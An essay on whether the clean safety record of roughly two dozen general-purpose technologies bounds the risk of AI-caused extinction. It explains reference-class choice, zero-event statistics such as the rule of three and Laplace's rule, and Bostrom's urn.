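# Estimating catastrophe base rates from the short list of general-purpose technologies

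## What the technology record is supposed to show

A general-purpose technology is one that much of an economy uses, that keeps improving, and that makes many further inventions possible. Examples include electricity, the steam engine and the computer, which changed how people work, travel and fight. People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity often argue that it is the next in a long series of such technologies, none of which killed everyone.

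Part of the argument's appeal is that it needs no theory of how AI works. An insurer can price fire cover for a house without knowing what might set it alight, by looking at how often similar houses burned. The doubter does much the same with technologies. In steps, the reasoning runs:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. There have been about two dozen general-purpose technologies.
3. None of them caused human extinction.
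4. So the chance that AI will cause human extinction is low.

The premises are all plausible, but each depends on an unstated choice, and a different choice can change the answer a great deal.

### The choices behind each step

A forecaster who calls AI a general-purpose technology is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to group it with. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, per case or per unit of time. The physicist Richard Feynman encountered a dispute over reference classes while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) reports that a range safety officer studied all earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, because the count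 included new designs whose faults engineers had not yet found. NASA officials had the same flight record but argued for a far lower figure because those rockets flew without crews.

One can also dispute whether general-purpose technologies are the right reference class for AI. Economists defined the class to study growth, and its members are alike in how widely they spread, which may have little to do with how dangerous they are. Someone who classified AI as a weapon would start from a different base rate.

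The figure of two dozen depends on the list used; the one in a 2005 book by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar has 24 entries. The figure also assumes that each technology counts as one trial, meaning one opportunity for the catastrophe to occur. Each year of electricity's use could instead count as a separate trial. Counting that way requires a measure of exposure, the time or other quantity of use over which a catastrophe could have occurred. Feynman could use running time for the space shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds, with 13 of those failures in the first half of that time. Medical reviewers face the same issue when a drug trial reports no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to their work, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied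 and for how long. Exposure also differs between technologies, since people have used writing for thousands of years and the internet for only a few decades. The technologies are not independent trials either, because modern computers depend on electricity.

The safest of the three premises is that none of these technologies caused extinction, though it is safe partly for a bad reason, which is that nobody would be left to compile the list if one had. Extinction means the death of all humans, or of so many that the species cannot recover. A plague that killed one person in ten would be among the worst events in history, but more than seven billion people would survive it. Anyone who wants to count catastrophes short of extinction has to state a catastrophe threshold, the minimum harm for an event to count. They also have to decide when a disaster counts against a technology, for example whether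 a war counts against the railways that carried the troops.

The word "low" is also ambiguous. It can describe an upper bound, which is the highest rate still compatible with the record at a stated confidence level, or a best estimate, which is the single figure that best reflects everything someone knows. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example in which the two are very far apart. Suppose 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible in a scan, and none has a serious reaction. On that record alone, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.8%. But the doctors also know that the old agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients, and they have no reason to expect the new one to be much worse.

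Statisticians express such background knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown rate, and update it with the new record to get a posterior. Winkler and colleagues' prior averaged 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and their posterior averaged 0.022%. That best estimate is about one-eightieth of the upper bound, but both figures are correct because they measure different things.

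Confusing an upper bound with a best estimate can do harm in either direction. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others, and the family needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder. The best estimate of the test's false-alarm rate gave a probability of about 5%. The upper bound seemed more cautious, but it gave just under 2% and so understated the child's risk.

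### Twenty-four operations without a death

Suppose that a surgeon has performed a new operation on 24 patients and all of them lived. "No patient has died" is a fact about those 24 people. "You are very unlikely to die" is a claim about the next one, and it depends on the underlying risk, which nobody has observed. If every patient faces the same risk *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 24 survive is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 24 times. Quite different risks make a perfect run likely:

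| True risk of death per operation | Chance that all 24 patients survive |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 4 | 0.1% |

If an operation kills one patient in fifty, a surgeon who has performed it 24 times will more often than not have had no deaths. That record almost rules out a death rate of one in four and makes one in ten doubtful. But it does very little to distinguish one in fifty from one in a thousand, which is the difference that matters to a patient deciding whether to have a routine operation.

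The same arithmetic applies to 24 technologies if each counts as an independent trial with the same risk. Their record is strong evidence against a one-in-four chance that a general-purpose technology ends humanity, but weak evidence against a one-in-fifty chance, which most people would consider terrifying.

Surgeons do conclude that an operation is safe after a series of cases without adverse events. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) criticized surgeons who claimed zero mortality or even zero complications during the boom in keyhole surgery. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare a keyhole procedure the method of choice based on a single study. *How to do it*, a surgeon's account of difficult thyroid operations, notes that a new senior surgeon has to warn patients about complications that none of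 his or her own patients has had.

Early results sometimes understate a risk. In 2003 a children's heart unit in Belgrade began performing arterial switch operations, which correct a defect in the great arteries. *Paediatric cardiac surgery in Serbia* (Stajevic, 2013) reports initial successes, followed by a series of deaths that took mortality above 40%. After the unit reorganised its team, mortality fell below 8%. The early patients were therefore a poor guide to the later ones, and the risk changed with how well the staff worked together. Past trials are informative about the next one only to the extent that conditions stay similar.

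The space shuttle provides a comparison with the same number of cases, 24. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after liftoff on what would have been the programme's 25th mission, according to NASA's page on the flight, *STS-51L*. Before the accident, working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights in a row had a 79% chance on the engineers' figure and were nearly certain on the managers', so the flight record gave little evidence for choosing between estimates that differed a thousandfold.

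The details of the flights offered better evidence. The booster rockets' rubber seals were not designed to erode, but hot gas had eroded them on earlier missions. Because those missions returned safely, officials treated the erosion as acceptable. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. A count of disasters leaves out these near misses, which forecasters badly need when they have only a short, clean record.

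### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a worrying conclusion from much the same clean record. He compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Once a ball is out, people have no way to put it back. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and he attributes this to luck because he sees no sign that humanity has been especially careful or wise in its technology policy.

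Some people who base calculations on Bostrom's urn take a black ball to mean a technology that causes human extinction. Bostrom uses a lower threshold, the devastation of civilisation, by which he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. Even a 15% death toll would be more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War, as a share of population. He has a separate version of his hypothesis for extinction and other permanent ruin. A history without devastation is also a history without extinction, but a history without extinction can still include devastation, so a writer who switches definitions halfway changes which events are being counted.

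"By default" also qualifies the claim. Bostrom means under something like present conditions, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. That invention would be a black ball even if extraordinary policing could contain it. *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a popular version of the argument by Bostrom and van der Merwe, omits "by default" and keeps only "invariably destroys", which does not allow for that possibility.

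The definition also covers only the civilisation that invents the technology. Bostrom says the European inventions that made ocean travel possible could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. He adds that some local populations may have caused their own collapse, as the people of Easter Island perhaps did by cutting down their forests.

The urn differs more subtly from the argument from general-purpose technologies in that a black ball makes devastation extremely likely. A technology with a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation would count as grey, and a civilisation that drew it would usually survive and might later remember it as harmless. If three of the 24 general-purpose technologies had each carried a risk of that size, and the others none, there would still have been a 73% chance that none of them ended civilisation. So the absence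 of black balls doesn't rule out some very dangerous grey ones.

Bostrom's case for luck rests partly on examples of this kind. Before the first nuclear test, American physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 their successors calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in it would not contribute. Bostrom calls it lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation and not the earlier one. This is suggestive, but it shows only that experts can err on such matters, and the atmosphere was never going to burn. The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that luck is notoriously hard to prove. He has a point, but it applies equally to the claim that the risk was low,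 because a low risk and a lucky escape would leave the same record of survival.

Ćirković also considers the urn a very crude model of how technology develops, because engineers can often see what lies ahead instead of drawing blindly. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Progress Forum, adds that the draws affect one another: a cheap and effective vaccine can remove the danger of an engineered disease, so the colour of one ball depends on which others have already been drawn. The essay also claims that statistics cannot decide whether the urn holds a black ball until someone draws one or the urn is empty. This is true if deciding means being certain, but each harmless draw should still make a reasonable person at least slightly less worried about the next, provided that the next ball comes from the same urn.

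How much less worried we should be depends on how many draws there have been, and Bostrom and the doubters count these very differently. Bostrom's urn holds scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies as well as machines, and humanity has drawn a great many of them. The doubters count 24 general-purpose technologies, which economists chose for their effect on growth.

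## Deciding which technologies belong on the list

Counting general-purpose technologies requires a rule for telling them apart from other inventions. The usual three criteria (pervasive use, scope for improvement and complementary innovation) come from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, which shaped most later work on the subject. They considered a technology pervasive if it spread to most sectors of the economy, and they expected its improvement to keep lowering users' costs.

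Most technologies have all three properties to some extent. Screws, for example, hold machines together in every industry, have improved over the centuries, and make many other products possible. The criteria don't include a threshold for how much of each property is enough, and the length of the list depends on where a forecaster sets it.

The economists who drew up the 24-item list later described a more detailed test. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2018), give six characteristics, with examples:

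| Characteristic | Example |
|---|---|
| It develops together with the technologies that support it | Engineers use computers to design chips, which then go into better computers |
| It makes further inventions possible | Electricity helped make the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the Internet possible |
| Some of those inventions change the economy, politics or society | Modern computing led to social media, which changed political communication |
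| It has no close substitutes | Most devices that run on electricity could not run on anything else |
| It has applications across much of the economy | Electricity has many uses; railways have one, but a great many industries needed it |
| It starts out crude and becomes more complex | The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990 |

A technology must have all six characteristics to make the list. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of them, but engineers had not made the cells efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt. Because a technology must reach that point to qualify, the list leaves out technologies that people abandoned, including any they abandoned because of the danger.

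Bekar and his co-authors deliberately left economic growth out of the test because they wanted to investigate whether general-purpose technologies raise growth, and a definition that required growth would have settled the question in advance. The same applies to harm. If a technology had to be good for humanity to qualify, the list would exclude harmful technologies by definition.

### The 24 items

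Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005) traced how these technologies changed the West over the last 10,000 years in *Economic Transformations*. Copies of their list differ on whether they include money and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Some include money and stop at biotechnology, for a total of 24. Others include both money and nanotechnology, for 25, and some add AI.

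The best guide to what the authors intended is a list that Lipsey presented at a conference in Berlin two years after the book came out. Lipsey (2007), in *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory*, included nanotechnology but not money. His list has 25 entries, although the numbering stops at 24 because the last two share a number. One entry is the heavy plough, which Lipsey said had every feature of a general-purpose technology except multiple uses. Without the plough there are 24, so these are almost certainly the items in the book:

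| | Technology | Common use in the West |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestication of plants | 9000–8000 BC |
| 2 | Domestication of animals | 8500–7500 BC |
| 3 | Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC |
| 4 | Wheel | 4000–3000 BC |
| 5 | Writing | 3400–3200 BC |
| 6 | Bronze | 2800 BC |
| 7 | Iron | 1200 BC |
| 8 | Water wheel | Early medieval period |
| 9 | Three-masted sailing ship | 15th century |
| 10 | Printing | 16th century |
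| 11 | Steam engine | Late 18th to early 19th century |
| 12 | Factory system | Late 18th to early 19th century |
| 13 | Railway | Mid 19th century |
| 14 | Iron steamship | Mid 19th century |
| 15 | Internal combustion engine | Late 19th century |
| 16 | Electricity (Lipsey's entry is the dynamo) | Late 19th century |
| 17 | Motor vehicle | 20th century |
| 18 | Airplane | 20th century |
| 19 | Mass production | 20th century |
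| 20 | Computer | 20th century |
| 21 | Lean production | 20th century |
| 22 | Internet | 20th century |
| 23 | Biotechnology | 20th century |
| 24 | Nanotechnology | Some time in the 21st century |

Replacing nanotechnology with money leaves the total at 24 but changes how much evidence the list provides, since people have used money for thousands of years and have barely begun to use nanotechnology. Adding AI is a worse mistake for a forecaster. The list should supply past cases to compare AI with, and anyone who counts AI among the harmless ones has already assumed what the forecast is meant to estimate.

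The list also leaves out some technologies that meet its authors' criteria. Lasers are useful in astronomy, shops and hospitals, and Bekar and colleagues say they meet the criteria. But Lipsey described the technologies on his list as having transformed society, and lasers fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval.

### Why some economists count three and others two dozen

Some economists would make the list much shorter. In *General purpose technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) reserve the term for new ways of making and inventing things that affect the whole economy for a long time, and they say electricity and information technology are probably the two most important so far. Economists who take this kind of view often recognise only two or three cases since the industrial revolution: steam, electricity and, with more argument, information technology. Bresnahan and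 Trajtenberg were more generous and thought "a handful" existed in every historical period, though that remark gives no total.

Bekar and colleagues prefer a long list because they want to study how general-purpose technologies interact. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics all depend on computers and electricity, and a list with one entry per era would hide those connections, along with how new technologies compete with old ones and replace them. Economists have also found the concept useful for studying the water wheel, the internal combustion engine and the Internet, and a very short list would rule out such work.

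These are good reasons for someone who studies growth, but they are irrelevant to whether 24 items are a better guide to extinction risk than three. A forecaster who uses the long list gets a more reassuring record without having justified the choice of list.

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that general-purpose technologies are a useful category. In 2011 he pointed out that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, can have large effects on productivity and much else, while a felt-tipped pen has more general uses but is only a slight improvement on what people had before. Bekar and colleagues reply that felt-tipped pens fail their test because the pens have many close substitutes. They largely concede the point about the cotton gin, saying that their theory allows other inventions to have some of the same effects.

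More generally, they say that general-purpose technologies differ from others as "a matter of degree", so some technologies will always fall just short of qualifying. They compare this to how economists talk about monopolies and competitive industries, even though the number of firms in an industry ranges from one to very many.

This is a decent answer for growth theory, which can leave borderline cases undecided, but anyone counting trials has to put each one in or out. The concession about the cotton gin also weakens the doubter's argument. If inventions outside the class can have similar effects, then the 24 harmless general-purpose technologies are only part of the record of powerful technologies. Some of the most dangerous inventions may be missing from the list, and economists disagree about whether nuclear fission qualifies as a general-purpose technology.

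In a review of the 2005 book, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) asked why the list included the wheel and the engine but not the screw, the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever. He also had doubts about ships and printing presses. Electricity is an input into the production of many other goods, whereas a ship only moves things and a press only reproduces information, although the cargo or text can be almost anything.

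The authors offer two definitions. The stricter one requires a technology to have many uses, while the looser one, which they prefer, requires only wide use across the economy. They defend including the three-masted ship, which carried freight, passengers and messages, was used for war and exploration, and had no substitute for crossing oceans until the iron steamship. The trade it made possible also encouraged marine insurance and joint-stock companies. This case is reasonable, but it relies on the looser definition. The stricter one would remove printing, the three-masted ship, the railway, the motor vehicle, the airplane and presumably the iron steamship, leaving 18 technologies. But the looser one makes it hard to exclude the heavy plough, since Lipsey thought agriculture may have been 95% of the economy that the plough transformed.

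Patent citations may not be a reliable way to decide whether a technology belongs on the list. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used them to test whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. They found that later patents cited electricity patents less often, and from a narrower range of fields, than one would expect, and they concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues object that inventors of televisions and washing machines seldom cite electricity in their patents, although their products would be useless without it. Electricity also looks less general than chemicals on this measure, so they are surely right that the measure is flawed.

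They go further and argue that a failed search can almost never prove that a technology falls outside the class, because later research might find characteristics that historians missed. The exceptions are simple things like felt-tipped pens, whose uses someone could check one by one. If they are right, it's easier to add technologies to the list than to remove them, and every harmless addition makes the record look safer.

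### Merging, splitting and unfinished items

The steam engine, the railway and the iron steamship are three separate entries on the list. One could argue for combining them, since early locomotives and steamships were applications of the steam engine. Carlaw and Lipsey, in *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs* (2007), offer a way to defend keeping them separate. They sort general-purpose technologies into classes such as materials, power sources and transport. Technologies within a class tend to compete, while those in different classes often help each other. The steam engine competed with the water wheel as a power source, whereas the steamship competed with the sailing ship. Railways also remained in use after steam, because trains could switch to diesel and electricity.

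That answer is more useful to an economist than to a forecaster, who needs to know where a catastrophe would have come from. If steam power itself were dangerous, the danger could have appeared in all three technologies, so they would be close to one trial. A danger from fast travel, such as the spread of disease, could have come from a train or a ship but not from an engine pumping water out of a mine.

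The same choice arises for the internal combustion engine, the motor vehicle and the airplane, and for smelting, bronze and iron. The list counts the computer and the Internet separately, but *Has the ICT Revolution Run its Course?* (Carlaw, Lipsey and Webb, 2007) combines them with some related technologies into a single item, "programmable computing networks", because all of them use what the paper calls flexible machine logic. Lipsey acknowledged the change in Berlin and said that he had kept the two separate to follow common usage and the book. On this revised view, the total was already 23 by 2007.

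Three other entries are ways of organising work: the factory system, mass production and lean production (a method Japanese manufacturers developed to cut waste and keep stocks low). Mokyr thought "factory production" might be too vague to qualify. Lipsey and his co-authors include such methods because they define technology as all the ideas that specify how to create economic value.

It is hard to imagine how lean production could have killed everyone, so it barely counts as a survived trial. But a forecaster who drops items one at a time because they look harmless can get almost any answer. A better reason for leaving out these three is that they are ways of organising people, and AI is not. Someone could state that rule without knowing how much harm any of them did, and it removes all three together.

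Nanotechnology should not count as a survived trial, however impressive it may become, because it has not yet been used enough to test whether it leads to catastrophe. In 2007 Lipsey admitted that it had not yet had a noticeable effect and included it because its potential seemed obvious. More than a decade later, Bekar and colleagues still described it as emerging. They also called biotechnology emerging, but people already use it in medicine and farming, so it has at least a short record.

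### Whether AI meets the criteria

The doubter's argument also requires AI to be a general-purpose technology, which was open to some doubt in 2023. *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) applied Lipsey and his co-authors' criteria to large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. It found it hard to say that they qualified, because few industries used them, those that did used them only as auxiliary tools, and it was too early to know what further inventions they would lead to. But the adoption studies it cited dated from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots became popular, so they are a poor guide to adoption now.

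Economists have since become more confident. In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025), a paper for the OECD, Calvino, Haerle and Liu reviewed the theory and early evidence and concluded that generative AI appears to have all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's properties. Their overall verdict was only that it has "considerable potential to qualify", and they warned that productivity gains might take time.

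Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. Light bulbs raised productivity growth while people were adopting them, but the boost faded once the market was saturated. General-purpose technologies, such as the dynamo, have longer-lasting effects, as do inventions that improve the process of inventing, such as the microscope. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) still call generative AI's effect on labour productivity uncertain.

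Whether this uncertainty affects AI's membership depends on the definition. Bekar and colleagues leave growth out of their test, so AI can qualify before anyone has measured its effect on the economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau require a lasting effect on the whole economy, which takes years to observe. AI's place is therefore more secure on a long list than on a short one, and a doubter who wants both a secure first premise and many past cases needs a broad definition. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adopts the definition from the 2005 book but acknowledges that it is very broad.

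AI may also not be a separate item on the list. If the computer and the Internet count as one technology because both use flexible machine logic, then AI may belong with them, since AI programs run on the same machines. AI would then be the latest stage of computing rather than a new general-purpose technology, and the most relevant track record would be that of computing, which is a single case.

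### How to draw up a list

Ideally, someone who knew nothing about the harm each technology had done would choose the list. Nobody is that ignorant, but a forecaster can at least commit to a rule in advance, or borrow a list that other people made for another purpose. The 24-item list has this advantage, because its authors wanted to explain economic growth and not to reassure anyone about AI. A workable procedure is:

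1. Write down the criteria. They should specify whether a technology needs many uses or only wide use, and whether organisational methods and unfinished technologies count.
2. Choose a rule for merging related items, and apply it to AI as well.
3. Apply the criteria and the merging rule to every candidate before looking at harms. A forecaster who removes domestic animals after reading about epidemics is adjusting the record to suit the conclusion.
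4. Publish the whole list, with a reason for each borderline decision.
5. Report the result for a short, a middle and a long version.

The short version could be steam, electricity and information technology, and the long version the 24-item list. For a middle version, one can leave nanotechnology and the three organisational methods out of the 24, then merge smelting with bronze and iron, the steam engine with the railway and steamship, the internal combustion engine with the motor vehicle and airplane, and the computer with the Internet. This leaves 13 technologies.

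On the same assumptions as for the surgeon's 24 operations, the chance of a clean record is:

| Version | Items | Risk of 1 in 50 | Risk of 1 in 10 | Risk of 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 94% | 73% | 42% |
| Middle | 13 | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Long | 24 | 62% | 8% | 0.1% |

With the short version of the list, even a one-in-four risk of catastrophe would often produce no catastrophes, so the record rules out very little. The middle version makes a one-in-four risk implausible, but one in ten remains quite possible. Only the long version casts much doubt on one in ten, and none of the three provides much evidence against one in fifty.

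Single borderline items affect the estimate far less than the rule for merging related technologies. Adding the heavy plough, the laser and money to the long list of 24 items lowers the estimate only from 8% to 6%. A forecaster whose conclusion holds for the 24-item list but not for the 13-item list should say so, because the conclusion then depends on counting technologies such as the railway and the steamship as separate chances for humanity to destroy itself.

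## Computing a bound from a record with no extinctions

A forecaster can use a clean record to draw conclusions about the unknown risk per technology. One way is to find the highest risk at which a clean record would still be plausible, which gives an upper bound. Another is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in the next trial, which gives a figure about a third as large. The calculations here assume that each technology is an independent trial with the same risk, *p*.

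### The exact bound

By the same arithmetic as for the surgeon's patients, the chance that *n* technologies all leave humanity alive is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls as *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the 24-item list, the 24th root of 0.05 is about 0.883, so the bound is 11.7%. If each technology had an 11.7% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had a 5% chance of surviving all 24, and any higher risk would have made that chance smaller.

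The 5% error rate is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide to planning small medical trials, gives the same formula with any error rate in place of 0.05. For 24 clean trials, the bound is 5.6% at 75% confidence, 9.1% at 90% and 17.5% at 99%. These bounds all come from the same record, so a bound means little without its confidence level.

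### The rule of three

A 24th root is hard to compute mentally, but there is a shortcut. If *n* patients have had no bad outcomes, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/*n*. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, made this shortcut popular among doctors. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, traces the idea's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

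The three in the approximate bound 3/*n* comes from ln(0.05), which is −2.996. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the equation for the exact bound gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 2.996/*n*. The same steps at 99% confidence give 4.6/*n*.

For 24 technologies, the rule of three gives a bound of 12.5%, slightly above the exact 11.7%. The rule always overestimates the bound, and the error grows as the record gets shorter. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 patients but note that it does little harm even with 20, where it gives 15% instead of the exact 14%. With three technologies, the exact bound is 63%, but the rule gives 100%, which is useless because no probability can be higher.

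Eypasch and colleagues also applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. A bound of 12% corresponds to about 25 patients, so the smallest series had about as many patients as the list of general-purpose technologies has entries.

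### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, gives the chance of a catastrophe in the next trial. Unlike the bound, it requires a prior. Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. (Other priors give different answers.)

With a uniform prior, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over all values of *p*:

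∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

So before any technology was invented, the chance that none of the first 24 would cause extinction was 1 in 25, and the chance that none of the first 25 would was 1 in 26. Given that the first 24 didn't cause extinction, the chance that the 25th won't either is 1/26 divided by 1/25, which is 25/26, and the chance that it will is 1/26, or 3.8%.

If *k* of *n* trials ended in extinction, similar reasoning gives a chance of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will. This is the ordinary frequency with two imaginary trials added, one of which ended in extinction. With no real trials, the formula gives one half. The observed frequency is zero, so much of the 3.8% comes from the prior.

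Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. Gleeson, in a freeCodeCamp tutorial, quotes Laplace's calculation that after 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, the odds are 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace added that someone who understood the movements of the solar system should put the odds far higher. The rule is for people who know only the count, and most people who estimate the risk from a technology know more than that.

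### Why the estimate and the bound differ threefold

None of the five records in the table contains a catastrophe. The record with three trials is the short list of steam, electricity and information technology, and the one with 24 trials is the full list.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Exact 99% bound | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 20.0% |
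| 9 | 28.3% | 33.3% | 40.1% | 9.1% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| 81 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The exact 95% bound is about three times the Laplace estimate in every row. To see why, suppose someone starts with a uniform prior and then observes 24 clean trials. Their posterior is highest at zero and falls quickly, with a long tail of higher risks that are unlikely but still possible. Half of the probability lies below 2.7%. The tail raises the average, which is the Laplace estimate, to 3.8%, and 95% of the probability lies below 11.3%.

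That last figure is nearly the same as the exact bound, although the two mean slightly different things. We need a prior to say how likely it is that the risk is below a given value, so a 95% bound doesn't by itself mean that there is a 95% chance that the risk is lower. With a uniform prior, however, that is very nearly true. Winkler and colleagues describe a Bayesian version of the rule of three, due to Jovanovic and Levy, that gives 3/(*n* + 1) for this point on the curve, or 12% for 24 trials.

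The ratio is close to three because the curve is nearly exponential, and the 95% point of any exponential curve is about 3.0 times its average. The rule of three uses the same factor.

Dividing the number of extinctions by the number of technologies is also possible, and gives zero. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the risk that would make the observed record most probable. A record of 24 technologies can therefore yield 0%, 3.8% or 11.7%, depending on the method, without any mistake in the arithmetic.

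### How people misquote the two figures

The 12% figure is an upper bound on the chance of extinction from each new general-purpose technology, so someone worried about AI would be wrong to cite it as an estimate. A person who had believed all along that the risk was 12% would have expected nearly three extinctions among the 24 technologies, and would now have good reason to think the figure too high.

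The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on a probability, not the probability itself, and even careful writers blur the difference. Eypasch and colleagues correctly describe 3/*n* as the worst case compatible with the data, but they also say of surgical catastrophes that "their probability can in fact be calculated by a simple rule of thumb".

Drug regulators' guidance makes a similar substitution for side effects that never appear in a drug's trials and only come to light after doctors start prescribing it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the guidance tells companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to such effects, which can make them look more common than they are. If a company tested a drug on 300 people, for example, an effect that none of them had could be assigned the upper bound of 1 in 100 as its frequency, even if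 it really occurs in one patient in 50,000. Regulators do this because doctors report only some of the side effects they see, so a frequency based on those reports could be far too low.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of two further problems, which an example can show. Suppose one surgeon has had no deaths in 24 operations and another has had two. If a hospital uses the rule of three for the first surgeon and the plain frequency for the second, it gets 12.5% and 8.3%, and concludes that the surgeon with no deaths is more dangerous. Comparing AI's supposed base rate with the rate for a hazard that has killed people can go wrong in the same way.

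The other problem arises when people multiply bounds together. Suppose a disaster requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each has worked in all 24 of its tests. Multiplying the two exact 95% bounds gives 1.4%, while multiplying the two Laplace estimates gives 0.15%. The threefold difference between the methods becomes ninefold, and the 1.4% is considerably more pessimistic than a 95% bound on the chance that both safeguards fail.

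A high bound can also mislead when it comes from a short list. The bound is 63% for steam, electricity and information technology alone, and 11.7% for the full list of 24. The first bound is about five times higher because three cases provide less evidence than 24, not because those three technologies are more dangerous.

Doubters are more likely to make the opposite mistake and present the estimate as a ceiling, saying "the risk is at most 3.8%". If the true risk were 3.8%, 24 technologies would still have a 39% chance of causing no extinction, so the record can't rule out somewhat higher risks.

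A forecaster setting odds on the next technology needs an estimate, preferably from a better prior than Laplace's if one is available. The bound is for checking whether history refutes a claimed risk. The record does not quite refute a claimed risk of 10%, for example.

### How weakly 24 trials separate the possibilities

The chance of seeing no extinctions across 24 technologies is 79% if the true risk is 1% per technology, 29% if it is 5%, and 8% if it is 10%. The ratio of two of these chances measures how strongly the record favors one risk over the other. A clean record is about 2.7 times as likely at 1% as at 5%, so someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible should end up about 73% confident in the lower one, a real but modest shift given that the record covers some 10,000 years of technological history.

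The record is more useful when the candidate rates are further apart. Someone who starts with even odds between 1% and 10% should end up about 91% confident in 1%. But the record barely helps to distinguish 0.1% from 1%, where even odds become only 55 to 45 in favor of 0.1%.

A longer record would lower the bound, but only slowly. A forecaster needs 299 trials without an extinction to bring the 95% bound down to 1%, and almost 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. Seven technologies on the list came into common use during the 20th century. At that pace, the list would take nearly 4,000 more years to reach 300.

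Counting more inventions would reach 300 sooner, but the added ones have to be reasonable comparisons for AI. Adding 276 kitchen appliances would lower the bound to 1% without providing any evidence that AI is safer.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff made a calculation of this kind using past technologies, one of several reference classes he tried. He wanted a starting estimate of the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks.

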